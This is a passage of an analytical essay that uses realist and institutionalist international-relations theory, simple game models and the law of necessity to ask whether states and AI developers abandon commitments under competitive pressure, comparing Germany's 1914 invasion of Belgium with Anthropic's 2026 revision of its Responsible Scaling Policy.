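# Whether promises survive competition: self-help actors, vital interests and AI safety pledges

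## Self-help actors, their commitments and the ways they abandon them

A self-help actor has to secure its own survival because no higher authority reliably protects it or enforces its agreements. States are the usual example, and the companies that build the most advanced AI systems resemble them in some respects. Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about whether such actors keep their promises when doing so becomes dangerous. Two promises made 184 years apart illustrate this disagreement.

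In the *Treaty of London, 1839*, the five great powers of Europe (Austria, France, Great Britain, Prussia and Russia) guaranteed that Belgium would be "an Independent and perpetually Neutral State". On 4 August 1914 Germany, which had inherited Prussia's obligation, invaded Belgium on the way to France.

Anthropic (2023), the American company that makes the Claude models, promised in its first Responsible Scaling Policy to pause the development of more capable models, or delay their release, whenever its safety measures fell behind. It withdrew that promise on 24 February 2026, writing in the new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), that it could not commit unilaterally to what safety required of the whole industry.

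### Anarchy and self-help

In the study of international relations, anarchy means that no common authority makes and enforces rules for states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations*, this leads to self-help, in which each state is responsible for its own survival and defines its own interests.

Anarchy in this sense allows a good deal of order. States without a common sovereign still sign treaties, exchange ambassadors and mostly stay at peace. Even Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who shaped much of the realist view of international politics, accepted that law could exist between states. He expected them to interpret it to their own advantage and obey it when it suited them.

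AI companies live only partly in anarchy. Courts enforce their contracts and police guard their buildings. But as a rule, no court enforces a company's voluntary safety promises to the public, and no authority makes its rivals stop when it stops. An AI developer is therefore a self-help actor for some of its commitments and an ordinary subject of the law for the rest.

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capabilities. A safety pledge is such a developer's voluntary public promise about how it will train, test, secure or release its models. Many pledges have an if-then form. For example, if a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, the developer must first put stated safeguards in place against misuse of the model and theft of its weights (the numbers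 that make up a trained model). Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own 2023 policy. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require developers to publish such frameworks, so the practice is no longer wholly voluntary, but developers still choose much of what they promise.

### Interest and duty

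A normative commitment is a public promise, treaty duty or accepted rule that sets out what an actor ought to do even when doing otherwise would benefit it. That last condition matters because a ship's captain who keeps to the agreed side of a channel is following a rule, but doing so is plainly in his own interest, so his obedience isn't evidence of whether he respects rules.

The same difficulty affects every promise in quiet times. An actor may keep its word because that pays or because it thinks that right, and as long as keeping it pays, the two motives produce the same behaviour. Write *k* for what the actor expects to get from keeping the promise, *b* for what it expects from breaking it, and *d* for the weight it gives to the promise as such. The actor keeps the promise when

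*k* + *d* ≥ *b*.

If *k* is at least as large as *b*, the actor keeps its promise even when *d* is zero, so its conduct reveals something about *d* only when *b* exceeds *k*. An actor that still keeps its word then must have a *d* of at least *b* − *k*. One that breaks it must have a smaller *d*, but that *d* can be above zero, so the actor may still have meant the promise.

In practice, the inference is harder to draw. The value of *k* has to include later benefits, such as being trusted next time, so what looks like duty may be long-term self-interest. Outsiders also seldom observe *b* and *k*, and mostly rely on the actor's own account of how large the pressure was.

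Belgium is a useful case because the guarantee of its neutrality came under strain twice. In 1870 Prussia and France went to war, with Belgium a possible route between them, and Britain signed a treaty with each. The *Treaty between Her Majesty and the King of Prussia*, published in The London Gazette, records the two monarchs' "fixed determination" to maintain Belgian neutrality. *Germany and the Neutrality of Belgium*, a 1914 editorial comment in the American Journal of International Law, explains that each belligerent agreed to observe that neutrality and Britain agreed to defend it by force against whichever of them did not. Both armies kept out of Belgium, but this is weak evidence that Prussia had scruples about breaking its promise, since marching through would have added Britain to its enemies.

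Germany kept renewing its commitments in the years before 1914. In 1909 it ratified the 1907 Hague convention on neutral powers. A wartime speech hostile to Germany, reproduced on the website The Lonsdale Battalion, cites further assurances from 1911 and 1913. In the 1913 assurance, a minister said Germany would "most certainly respect" the treaties on Belgium. On 4 August 1914, Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg told the Reichstag, the German parliament, that German troops had occupied Luxemburg and were perhaps already in Belgium. He admitted that this was wrong and broke international law, and promised to make it good once Germany had reached its military goal. He argued that "necessity knows no law," that a French attack on the German flank might have been disastrous, and that "France could wait, but we could not wait."

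On the evening of 4 August 1914, Bethmann-Hollweg described the treaty protecting Belgian neutrality to the British ambassador as a scrap of paper, and within hours Britain was at war with Germany. He defended the phrase in a later interview, in *The Scrap of Paper, 4 August 1914*, and maintained that only "the struggle for existence" had compelled Germany to march into Belgium.

If he was right, Germany is a clear case of an actor that acknowledged its duty and overrode it to survive. But he had to justify the invasion, and by his own account France had declared that it would respect Belgian neutrality as long as its opponent did. In the modern edition of a speech given the same day, *Reichstag President Johannes Kaempf Speech on the Outbreak of War* (Kaempf, 1914), the editors attribute the invasion to the Schlieffen Plan, Germany's strategy for beating France quickly before turning on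 Russia. The 1914 editorial also reprints a passage from a 1911 book by the German general Friedrich von Bernhardi, who sketched an advance through Holland and Belgium with its right wing on the coast. He insisted that the example was theoretical, but recommended the advance because success there "would lead straight on Paris". Germany could not wait partly because its own generals had settled on a plan that depended on speed. Still, it did face two great powers at once, and its fear may have been real.

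### Four forms of abandonment

An actor abandons a commitment when it stops treating the commitment as binding. It can violate the commitment, lawfully withdraw from it, rewrite it or reinterpret it. Germany broke its promise while the rule was still in force, and admitted doing so. The other three methods are less conspicuous.

A broken rule remains a standard by which others can judge the violator, which is why Bethmann-Hollweg could speak of compensation at all. Most violations are far smaller than his. In a review from October 2024, Anthropic (2026) lists a round of safety tests that it finished three days after the three-month deadline in its own policy. This small violation led Anthropic to rewrite the policy, extending the interval to six months.

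Lawful withdrawal means leaving by an exit that the agreement provides. The victors of the First World War founded the League of Nations to keep the peace. Its Covenant let a member leave on two years' notice, and Japan and Germany both gave notice in 1933. A lawful exit can still do harm, as when Japan left after the League had condemned its conquest of Manchuria.

Rewriting a promise means changing its text by an accepted procedure. Parties to a treaty generally need one another's consent for this, whereas a company that made its promise alone can also amend it alone. The 2023 policy required only that Anthropic's board approve changes after consulting a trust that the company had set up, and Anthropic used this procedure for the withdrawal of February 2026. Anthropic presented the change as a separation of its own plans from its recommendations to the industry, while Semafor's *Anthropic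 eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported it as a dropped pledge, and the two descriptions are compatible. An actor that gives up a commitment may still do what it had promised. In April 2026 the company clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, though it no longer promised to, and it later put off a training run by at least six weeks, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

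The 2026 rewrite was also anticipatory abandonment, which means dropping a commitment before it becomes hard to keep. Anthropic said it feared that a developer might pause while less careful rivals moved ahead and set the pace. It wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

An actor that reinterprets a promise keeps the words but changes how it applies them. The same 2024 review contains a mild example. The policy named certain placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could act autonomously, and Anthropic replaced them without amending the policy, although one could read an ambiguous passage as requiring an amendment. The company thought the new test was stronger and disclosed the matter itself, so this example matters less than who gets to interpret the policy. Under the 2025 version, Anthropic's chief executive or its Responsible Scaling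 Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, resolved unintended ambiguities. When no court can rule on what a promise means, the actor that made it tends to decide, much as Hobbes expected of states.

Counting only violations makes self-help actors look more faithful to their commitments than they are, because an actor that can easily withdraw from a commitment has no need to violate it.

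A conditional pledge binds only while stated facts about rivals hold. When they cease to hold, the pledge lapses, and acting against it is not a breach. The Hague convention that forbade belligerents to move troops across neutral territory is an example. Under its Article 20, it applied only if every belligerent was a party, and Serbia had not ratified it. Read literally, the convention did not bind Germany when it invaded Belgium in August 1914. The invasion did break the guarantee of 1839, which had no such clause.

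Among AI pledges, the 2026 policy has a comparable provision. If Anthropic is clearly ahead in building what it defines as a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that the model is safe, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If a rival catches up and Anthropic resumes, it will have kept its word. A pledge lapses, rather than being abandoned, when its text already included the condition for ending it and that condition is then met. The 2025 version noted that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. By the company's own account, no such event had yet forced it to act in February 2026, so the change counts as a rewriting rather than a lapse.

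### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

So far, "pressure" has meant what one actor gains by breaking its word. That gain usually depends on what the other side does, and two simple games describe the main possibilities. In each, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect (break the cooperative arrangement), with no one to enforce an agreement.

The prisoner's dilemma has four payoffs. The temptation, *T* = 5, is what a player gets by defecting while the other cooperates. The reward, *R* = 3, is what each gets when both cooperate. The punishment, *P* = 1, is what each gets when both defect. The sucker's payoff, *S* = 0, is what a player gets by cooperating while the other defects. The first number in each cell of the table is the row player's payoff.

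| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the other player cooperates: defecting brings 5 instead of 3. Suppose the other defects: defecting brings 1 instead of 0. Defection is better either way, so two players who care only about these payoffs both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3. A promise to cooperate changes nothing unless something attaches a cost to breaking it. (If the players meet again and again, the future can supply that cost.)

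The stag hunt takes its name from a story in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can leave his post to chase a hare alone. Swapping the two highest numbers above produces a stag hunt, because joint cooperation then gives each player 5 and defecting on a cooperator gives 3.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

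Each player now does best by cooperating if the other cooperates, so the only remaining reason to defect is fear that the other will. A player who thinks the other will cooperate with probability *p* expects 5*p* from cooperating and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) from defecting, so cooperation is worthwhile when *p* exceeds one third. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is not worthwhile at any value of *p*.

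The games therefore call for different remedies: believable information about the other side can restore cooperation in a stag hunt, while a prisoner's dilemma needs a change in the payoffs. Outsiders often can't easily tell which game is being played. Bethmann-Hollweg described a failed stag hunt, in which Germany moved through Belgium because it believed France was about to. Bernhardi's sketch of the road to Paris reads more like the temptation in a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic called its own predicament a collective action problem, but the outcome it feared, pausing while others do not, is the sucker's payoff in both games. The difference lies in what a developer would want if all its rivals paused. It is in a prisoner's dilemma if it would still want to race, and in a stag hunt if it would prefer to pause with them.

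Neither table records whether a player who ends up with 0 has lost some money or has ceased to exist, and for realists that difference decides whether a promise holds. A vital interest is one whose loss would end the actor's existence or its independence. The vital-interest condition is the claim that self-help actors abandon a commitment when, and only when, keeping it endangers such an interest. That danger is not sufficient for abandonment if an actor keeps its word at the risk of its own existence, and it is not necessary if an actor drops a commitment while its survival and independence are secure. Germany in 1914 fits both parts of the condition if its chancellor's account is true. Anthropic in 2026 is harder to fit, unless a danger that an actor merely expects counts as a danger.

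## The realist argument that survival overrides promises

Realists have long argued that promises give way when survival is at stake. They disagree about much else, but most versions of the argument fit into five steps:

1. No authority stands above self-help actors to enforce what they promise one another.
2. No such actor can be sure what its rivals intend.
3. An actor must survive in order to pursue any other aim.
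4. In some situations, keeping a promise endangers the actor's survival.
5. In those situations, the actor therefore gives up the promise.

Even if survival is necessary for every other aim, it doesn't quite follow that every actor will put it first when it is threatened. Realists also have to assume that actors recognise danger and respond to it rationally. The claim that survival overrides promises can mean either that actors will break promises to survive or that they are justified in doing so, and writers in this tradition have often moved from one meaning to the other.

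The argument supports only half of the vital-interest condition. It gives a reason to expect actors to abandon promises that endanger their survival, but not to expect them to keep their promises the rest of the time, and many realists do not expect them to.

### Athens at Sparta and Melos

In 432 BC, the year before Athens and Sparta went to war, Sparta's allies accused Athens of breaking a thirty-year truce. Thucydides reports in *The Peloponnesian War* that some Athenian envoys, who were in Sparta on other business, asked to speak but did not try to answer the charges. They said that fear had first driven Athens to build its empire, and that honour and interest came later. Once most of its subjects hated it, they said, Athens could no longer safely let go, because any city that left would join Sparta. They added that nobody had ever let justice stop him from gaining something by force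 when he had the chance.

The envoys' point about letting go is the survival argument. Their remark about justice is much broader, because it covers any gain. Yet they also praised rulers who respect justice more than their position compels them to, and counted themselves among such rulers. They claimed to give duty some weight but denied that it ever outweighs a large enough prize.

In 416 BC Athens sent thirty-eight ships and more than 3,000 soldiers to Melos, a small island that Spartans had colonised. The Melians had stayed neutral until Athens plundered their land. The Athenian envoys refused to discuss right and wrong, which they said were in question only "between equals in power". They demanded that Melos become a tributary ally, but the Melians offered friendly neutrality instead. The envoys replied that their subjects would take an independent Melos as a sign of Athenian weakness,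 so conquering it would make the empire safer.

Because the Athenians would listen only to arguments from interest, the Melians argued that destroying the "common protection" of fairness was unwise, since anyone, including Athens, might one day need to appeal to it. They also argued that attacking one neutral would turn the others into enemies. The Athenians accepted both risks. The Melians refused to submit and counted on Sparta to help its kin, but Thucydides records no Spartan force arriving. Melos surrendered after a siege. The Athenians killed the men, sold the women and children into slavery and settled the island themselves.

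Athens had promised Melos nothing, so the case concerns a general rule of conduct. It is also a poor example of survival overriding that rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Melos posed no real threat to Athens, and destroying it did not change the course of the war, which Athens lost. The Athenian envoys defined "security" so broadly that it included what their subjects might think of them. The Melians did have a vital interest at stake, and they risked their existence to keep their independence. When an actor can't protect both its existence and its independence, telling it to put survival first doesn't settle what it should do.

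During the siege, Athenian troops at Pylos were also plundering Spartan territory. The Spartans let their own people plunder Athenians in response. Their peace treaty with Athens had weakened, but they did not renounce it over this moderate injury.

Thucydides explained that he could not remember speeches word for word, so he made each speaker say what he thought the occasion demanded, while keeping to the general sense of what was said. He therefore shaped the Melians' arguments as well as the Athenians', and the envoys' opinions are not necessarily his own, though readers often treat them that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads the whole work, in which Athens goes on to overreach in Sicily, as a warning against power without moderation. Thucydides did write in his own voice that the growth of Athenian power alarmed Sparta and made war inevitable, and he thought this was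 the real reason the truce collapsed. He believed that fear could destroy a treaty, which is a narrower claim than the one the envoys made at Melos.

### Machiavelli and Hobbes on keeping faith

In *The Prince*, his sixteenth-century book of advice for rulers, Machiavelli wrote that a wise ruler should not keep his word when doing so would work against him and his reasons for giving it no longer hold. He argued that people are bad and will not keep their word to the ruler either, though he accepted that the advice would be wrong if everyone were good.

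Machiavelli used two different thresholds for breaking a promise without distinguishing them. In one passage, he says necessity forces a ruler to act against good faith "in order to maintain the state", but that the ruler should keep to the good whenever he can. Elsewhere he applies a far weaker test, allowing the ruler to break a promise once it has become a disadvantage.

An obvious objection is that nobody will trust a ruler who follows this advice. Machiavelli answered that people are so simple, and so absorbed in present needs, that a deceiver will always find someone to deceive. His example was Pope Alexander VI, who according to Machiavelli did nothing but deceive and always succeeded. This is weak evidence that deception would keep working among a few rivals who watch one another closely.

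Hobbes, in *Leviathan*, compared kings to gladiators, with their weapons pointing and their eyes fixed on one another. He thought a promise could bind without an enforcer, despite his famous remark that covenants without the sword are "but words". A covenant, in his sense, is an agreement that leaves at least one side to perform later. If neither side has yet performed and no common power stands over them, the covenant becomes void once either side reasonably suspects that the other will not perform. But that suspicion must come from something that happened after the agreement because, he reasoned, a fear that did not stop someone from promising cannot excuse him from performing.

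Hobbes applied this to states, arguing that a weaker prince who makes a bad peace out of fear must keep it unless a new and just cause of fear arises. In his reply to a character he called the Foole, he also argued that it is unreasonable to cheat a partner who has already kept their side of the agreement.

By this rule, Germany could not use its position between France and Russia to excuse invading Belgium, because that position was already familiar when its minister gave the assurance of 1913. Russia's mobilisation in July 1914 was new and might have counted as an excuse. Anthropic could likewise foresee in 2023 that its rivals might not pause when it did. But Hobbes might not have thought Anthropic's pledge binding at all, because he held that a bare promise about the future, made for nothing in return, creates no obligation.

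One weakness of the rule is that without a common power, each side judges whether its own fears are just. The argument may also overstate how dangerous international life is. Hobbes based his account of life without government on the rough equality of individuals, since even the weakest can kill the strongest, but states are far less equal. He also conceded that rivalry between states does not produce the same misery, because kings protect the industry of their subjects. If states can live tolerably under anarchy, their survival is in question less often than his comparison of kings to gladiators suggests.

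### Carr and Morgenthau

E. H. Carr, a British historian and former diplomat, published *The Twenty Years' Crisis* in 1939, after the League of Nations had failed to stop Japan, Italy and Germany. He argued that a political treaty reflects the strength of its parties when they sign it. A state that later grows stronger will resent the terms, while the states that benefit from them will invoke the sanctity of treaties. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz cites Carr in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* when he writes that powerful states often get their way peacefully where weaker ones fail or have to fight. A strong state that has kept its promises may therefore never have faced a hard choice about whether to break them.

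Carr, himself a realist, raised a serious objection to realism. He thought a consistent realist has no goal to act for and no basis for moral judgment, and that effective politics needs both. A realist can reply that this is an objection to realism as a guide to life, not as a forecast of how leaders will behave. But if leaders need moral purposes in order to act, the forecast must take those purposes into account.

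Hans Morgenthau, whose *Politics Among Nations* (1948) taught realism to generations of American students, thought that moral rules do constrain states. He observed that states follow most international law without compulsion because it generally suits them all. He also thought that moral rules make statesmen refuse some useful methods altogether. He noted that the Republic of Venice planned or attempted about two hundred assassinations for its foreign policy between 1415 and 1525, and he believed that later governments had come to regard such methods as unacceptable. He thought that power decides only a minority of cases, but that these tend to be the important ones.

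In those cases he saw one duty giving way to another. He argued that an individual may sacrifice himself for a principle, but a government has no right to sacrifice the people in its care. He could therefore defend some broken promises on moral grounds and still condemn a government that broke one merely for gain.

Morgenthau also believed that moral restraint had once been stronger. Waltz quotes his view that choosing officials democratically and making them answerable to voters "destroyed international morality as an effective system of restraint". The aristocrats who ran European diplomacy had shared a code, but their successors answered to national publics. If he was right, how much danger it takes for a state to break a promise depends partly on who governs it.

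The main difficulty for Morgenthau is that he lets leaders decide when survival overrides a promise, and they have a strong incentive to claim that survival required whatever they wanted to do. He could reply that prudence is a skill and that others can criticise how a leader used it. That is reasonable as ethics, but it gives no way to predict which promises leaders will break.

### Waltz and the pressure to imitate

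Waltz tried to explain the pattern without relying on leaders' choices. His *Theory of International Politics* (1979) founded neorealism, which explains state behaviour mainly by anarchy and the distribution of power. He argued that when some states do well, others copy them or fall behind. Suppose ten states promise not to build a weapon, and two build it anyway. If the weapon wins wars, those two will conquer or intimidate the other eight unless the eight build it too. After some years, hardly any state still keeps the promise, even if most of the leaders believed in it.

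Classical realism and Waltz's theory differ mainly in how they explain broken promises. In classical realism, a leader weighs the promise against the danger and decides to give it up, whereas in Waltz's theory competition produces the same result whatever leaders believe. A leader's letters and speeches can therefore support the classical account, but Waltz's needs evidence about what happened to the states that kept their word.

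Selection works by removing losers, but Waltz himself remarked that few states die while many firms do. If elimination is rare, competition must shape states mainly through imitation, which depends on what leaders notice and believe. A neorealist can reply that states learn from the few deaths that do occur, as when Germany and the Soviet Union divided Poland in 1939. That is plausible, but governments still have to decide what the lesson was. The argument also assumes that keeping promises is a handicap, but competition will favour faithful states if they attract more allies.

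Waltz borrowed this reasoning from the economics of firms, so it may fit AI companies better than states. A developer that keeps an expensive safety pledge could lose investors and staff to a competitor that doesn't, even if its managers are sincere. This would happen only if investors, staff and customers didn't value the pledge enough to offset its cost.

### Fear, relative gains and cheating

Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, brought strategic calculation back into the theory. He assumed that states live in anarchy, have some power to hurt one another, cannot be certain of one another's intentions, want above all to survive, and think strategically about how to do so. No single assumption makes a state aggressive, but he argued that together they lead states to fear one another, rely on themselves and seek as much power over their rivals as they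 can get.

If more power always makes a state safer, as Mearsheimer concluded, then any promise that lets a rival gain power endangers the state's survival a little, and almost every promise is at risk of being broken almost all the time. He acknowledged that other realists, including Waltz, think states mainly want to preserve the existing balance of power. On their view, a promise can put a state at a disadvantage without endangering its survival.

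His premise that no one enforces promises is roughly right, but he allowed an exception for third parties who punish an aggressor out of self-interest. Britain's treaties of 1870 had turned that possibility into a threat against both Prussia and France. The degree of anarchy also varies by area. *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* (Keohane and Martin, 1995), a reply to Mearsheimer, points to the European Court of Justice, whose judges turned political disputes among member states into legal ones and extended European law deep into national legal systems.

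Mearsheimer accepted that states cooperate, and cited the arms control agreements of the Cold War. But he thought two worries limit this cooperation. One is cheating, which is especially dangerous in military affairs because a cheat may gain a decisive lead before anyone can respond. The other is relative gains, because a state cares how its gains compare with its partner's as well as how large they are.

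Joseph Grieco, a realist on whose 1988 article Mearsheimer drew, put relative gains into a formula. If *x* is a state's own payoff, *y* its partner's and *w* the weight it gives to the gap between them, the value of an outcome is

*U* = *x* − *w*(*y* − *x*).

In the stag hunt described earlier, two cooperators get 5 each, with no gap between them, so *U* is 5. A player who defects on a cooperator gets 3 while the other gets 0, so the defector's *U* is 3 + 3*w*. Once *w* is greater than two thirds, defecting on a cooperator is worth more than cooperating, so the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma and trust no longer helps.

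The size of *w* depends on the situation. Keohane and Martin cite the political scientist Duncan Snidal's finding that relative gains are unlikely to prevent much cooperation when the absolute gains are substantial or when more than two states are involved. If two of three rivals cooperate, both pull ahead of the third, so a state that refuses a deal because its partner would gain falls behind if the other two make one. Mearsheimer conceded that relative gains matter less when the threat of aggressive war is low, for example because nuclear forces can survive a first strike. Relative gains should therefore be less of an obstacle to cooperation in a race among several AI developers than in a contest between two, unless the developers expect the winner to take everything.

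### How much danger breaks a promise

Realists argue that survival comes first, but they seldom explain how much risk an actor will accept. Slenzok objects in *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism* that Mearsheimer treats national survival as an absolute goal, and attributes the mistake to a neglect of economics.

A small calculation shows how much depends on this. Let *g* be the net advantage of keeping a promise in ordinary times, including any weight the actor gives to the promise as such. Let *q* be the extra probability of destruction that comes with keeping it, and *L* the loss if destruction happens. The actor keeps the promise when

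*g* ≥ *qL*.

If survival has absolute priority, *L* is infinite, and the slightest extra risk breaks any promise. States would then never limit their weapons or depend on an ally if either added any risk, which is hard to reconcile with how they behave. If *L* is very large but finite, a promise can hold despite some added risk. If *g* is 10 and *L* is 1,000, it holds until the added risk passes 1 percent. The realist argument then depends on the sizes of these quantities, and evaluating it requires an estimate of *q*.

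Realists often answer that under uncertainty a state must assume the worst. Keohane and Martin reply that planning for the worst case makes states give up benefits, and that better information reduces the need for it. They are institutionalists, who accept that states are self-interested and live in anarchy but think international institutions can help them cooperate. In the example above, a government that puts the added risk at 2 percent expects to lose 20 and breaks its promise. If inspectors then show that its rival is complying, and the government lowers its estimate to half a percent, the expected loss falls to 5 and the government keeps its promise without any enforcement.

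Keohane and Martin cite, among other evidence, Ronald Mitchell's research on oil pollution at sea. Mitchell found that new treaty rules about ships' tanks greatly reduced deliberate discharges, with other plausible causes controlled for or absent. They also cite Martin's own work on the Falklands War of 1982, which found that members of the European Community joined British sanctions against Argentina partly because the Community's institutions linked the issue to a dispute over its budget. These cases show that institutions can change what states do, but they are weak evidence about survival, because neither the tanker rules nor the sanctions threatened the existence of the states that complied.

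Mearsheimer could therefore grant such findings and keep his main claim. He held that institutions largely reflect the distribution of power. In his account, NATO helped keep the peace, but as an American tool for managing the Soviet threat. Keohane and Martin point out that in 1990 he thought the alliance might disintegrate without that threat, but by 1995 it was expanding. They also ask why governments would invest so much in institutions that make no difference. In another reply, Ruggie (1995) recalls that American policymakers after the Second World War wanted institutions as well as a favourable balance of power, and that realists consistently opposed them.

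Mearsheimer's better defence concerns intentions. An inspector can count missiles but cannot observe what a government will want next year, and a state's intentions can be "benign one day and malign the next". Keohane and Martin don't claim that institutions can prevent war regardless of the balance of power. Information should therefore keep states from breaking promises out of mistaken fear, but it won't protect a promise when a rival means to attack or could strike before anyone read the inspectors' report.

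### Norms, interests and hypocrisy

So far both sides have assumed that a state knows its interests. Constructivists, who study how shared ideas shape what states want, dispute this. Alexander Wendt argued in a 1992 article, *Anarchy Is What States Make of It*, that anarchy alone doesn't produce self-help. States learn whether they are friends or enemies from how they treat one another. He later observed that five hundred British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones.

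If Wendt is right, realists cannot weigh a norm against an interest as if the two were separate. A government that sees itself as law-abiding may regard a breach as harm to itself, and may never contemplate some breaches at all. The norm also affects *q*, because a shared history of kept promises makes a neighbour look less dangerous.

The realist reply, as Waltz writes, is that under anarchy no state can count on its present friends to stay friendly. Mearsheimer gives the example of German reunification, which immediately worried the British and French governments despite decades of alliance. But both governments then joined Germany in signing the 1992 treaty that created the European Union, which makes the example awkward for him. Wendt accepted that once states have learned to distrust one another, they find it hard to stop. The disagreement is therefore largely about how durable trust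 is, and the history of treaties under threat offers better evidence on that than theory does.

Stephen Krasner, an American political scientist, described how rulers break norms even when they aren't in danger. In *Sovereignty: Organized Hypocrisy* (1999), he examined the norm that states should not interfere in one another's domestic affairs. Rulers have professed it for centuries but often broken it, a pattern Krasner called organized hypocrisy. At the Congress of Berlin in 1878, for example, the great powers made their recognition of Romania and Serbia conditional on religious equality inside those countries. Krasner thought rulers usually act on expected consequences rather than norms because norms conflict, power is unequal and no one has the authority to settle disputes.

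Machiavelli had similarly told rulers to appear faithful whatever they did. *The Prince* mentions an unnamed ruler, whom the editor identifies as Ferdinand of Aragon, who constantly preached peace and good faith but would have lost his reputation or his kingdom by practising them.

Constructivists can object that rulers would not bother to profess norms that had no force. Krasner answers that rulers face several audiences and may satisfy one with words and another with actions. This explains the hypocrisy, but it also implies that at least one audience cares about the norm and that a ruler faces some consequence for ignoring it. His account is a stronger objection to the claim that actors abandon commitments only when survival is at stake, since the great powers at Berlin were in no danger from Romania.

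Realists have so many explanations available that they can account for almost any outcome. Legro and Moravcsik (1998) make this criticism more generally in *Is Anybody Still a Realist?*, arguing that recent realists have dealt with awkward cases by borrowing their rivals' explanations, including domestic interests, shared beliefs, institutions and norms, and have let these outweigh material power. This leaves only the idea that states act rationally under anarchy, which liberals and institutionalists also accept. A realist of this kind can attribute a kept promise to long-term interest or a shared norm, and a broken one to survival, so no case counts against the theory.

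Legro and Moravcsik add that Morgenthau was more careful, since he set out a theory of interest and power before discussing law and morality separately. They propose to limit realism to three assumptions: that states are unified, rational actors in anarchy, that their preferences conflict, and that control over material resources decides who prevails. This version leads to a riskier prediction, that two states facing the same balance of power should both keep or both break similar promises, whatever norms they profess.

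Waltz lists Legro and Moravcsik among the scholars who consider realism obsolete, and replies that only the end of anarchy would make it so. He misses their point, because they want to repair realism. A more useful defence is that survival can explain extreme cases even if it doesn't explain every case. But a realist who argues this has to say which cases are extreme before knowing whether the promises were kept.

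## What counts as a vital interest

A realist who decides what was vital only after the event can never be wrong. Such a realist would conclude from Germany's invasion of Belgium in 1914 that German survival was at stake, and would have concluded that the danger was bearable if Germany had stayed out. Because the vital-interest condition fits either outcome, it can't show how much danger leads a state to break a promise. Leaders can use the same circular reasoning as an excuse, as the Athenian envoys did at Melos.

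To avoid circular reasoning, a researcher has to measure the danger to an actor without looking at whether it kept its promise. Three indicators make this possible: how likely the actor is to be eliminated (to lose its existence or independence), how soon that could happen, and whether the actor could avert it without breaking the promise.

### Measuring the danger in advance

The relevant probability is the extra risk from keeping the promise (*q* in the earlier calculation), not the total danger. Suppose a company has a 20 percent chance of failing this year if it breaks a promise and a 22 percent chance if it keeps it. The company is in serious trouble, but keeping the promise adds only 2 percentage points to its risk. Likewise, Germany would have faced France and Russia whether or not it respected Belgian neutrality. The extra risk of respecting it was the difference between Germany's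 risk under the best plan that avoided Belgium and its risk if it attacked through Belgium.

Breaking a promise can leave an actor worse off than keeping it. Germany's invasion of Belgium brought Britain into the war against Germany. An AI developer that drops a safety pledge to keep up with its rivals might release a model that causes a disaster and ruins the company.

How soon a threat could materialize matters because small risks accumulate. If the risk of elimination is 2 percent a year, the chance of elimination is about 18 percent within ten years (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and about 87 percent within a century. Over a long enough period, almost any lasting disadvantage looks like a threat to survival, so a fair test has to set the period in advance.

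If an actor could have escaped the danger by spending more money, accepting an ally's help or renegotiating, it broke its promise because it preferred not to do those things. Survival also can't be a good reason for breaking a promise if doing so would not reduce the danger.

Researchers can estimate all this from war plans, intelligence reports, company accounts and independent forecasts from before the decision. They can also ask people who don't know the outcome to judge the evidence, though that is hardly possible with a case as famous as Belgium. Later statements are less reliable, because a leader who has broken a promise has a strong incentive to say that survival was at stake.

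Whether to use the leaders' own estimates of the danger or those of outsiders depends on the theory. Classical realism requires that the leaders believed in the danger, even if they were mistaken, whereas Waltz's theory requires that the danger was real.

### Necessity in international law

International lawyers have worked for centuries on a similar problem, which is how to excuse a state that had no choice without excusing every state that claims it had none. Judges can use their tests to decide whether a breach is justified, but not to predict whether a government will commit one. Still, the lawyers had to define the idea in terms that someone could apply.

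As Sloane (2012) recounts in *On the Use and Abuse of Necessity*, early writers such as Hugo Grotius and Emer de Vattel held that a state could break an obligation if the state's existence depended on doing so. In 1832 Portugal seized British property that was protected by treaty to feed troops fighting an insurgency. The British Crown's own legal adviser thought Portugal could suspend the treaty for measures indispensable to its safety or "the very existence of the State".

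In 1837, British troops crossed into New York and destroyed the Caroline, an American ship that was helping rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, demanded that Britain show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Sloane grants that such threats may not have endangered the existence of the states that invoked them.

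The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, wrote the modern rule on necessity in Article 25 of its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A state may plead necessity only if breaking its obligation is "the only way" to protect "an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril". The breach must not seriously harm an essential interest of the states to which it owes the obligation, or of the international community. A state also cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the situation.

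Sloane objects that "essential interest" is a much looser term than "survival". He also points out that national courts and legislatures keep pleas of necessity under control, but the international system has no reliable equivalent.

The International Court of Justice, the UN's tribunal for disputes between states, used an earlier draft of the rule to decide the *Case Concerning the Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary / Slovakia)*, which it heard in 1997. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in a 1977 treaty to build a joint system of dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989, arguing that the dams would endanger its environment, including Budapest's drinking water.

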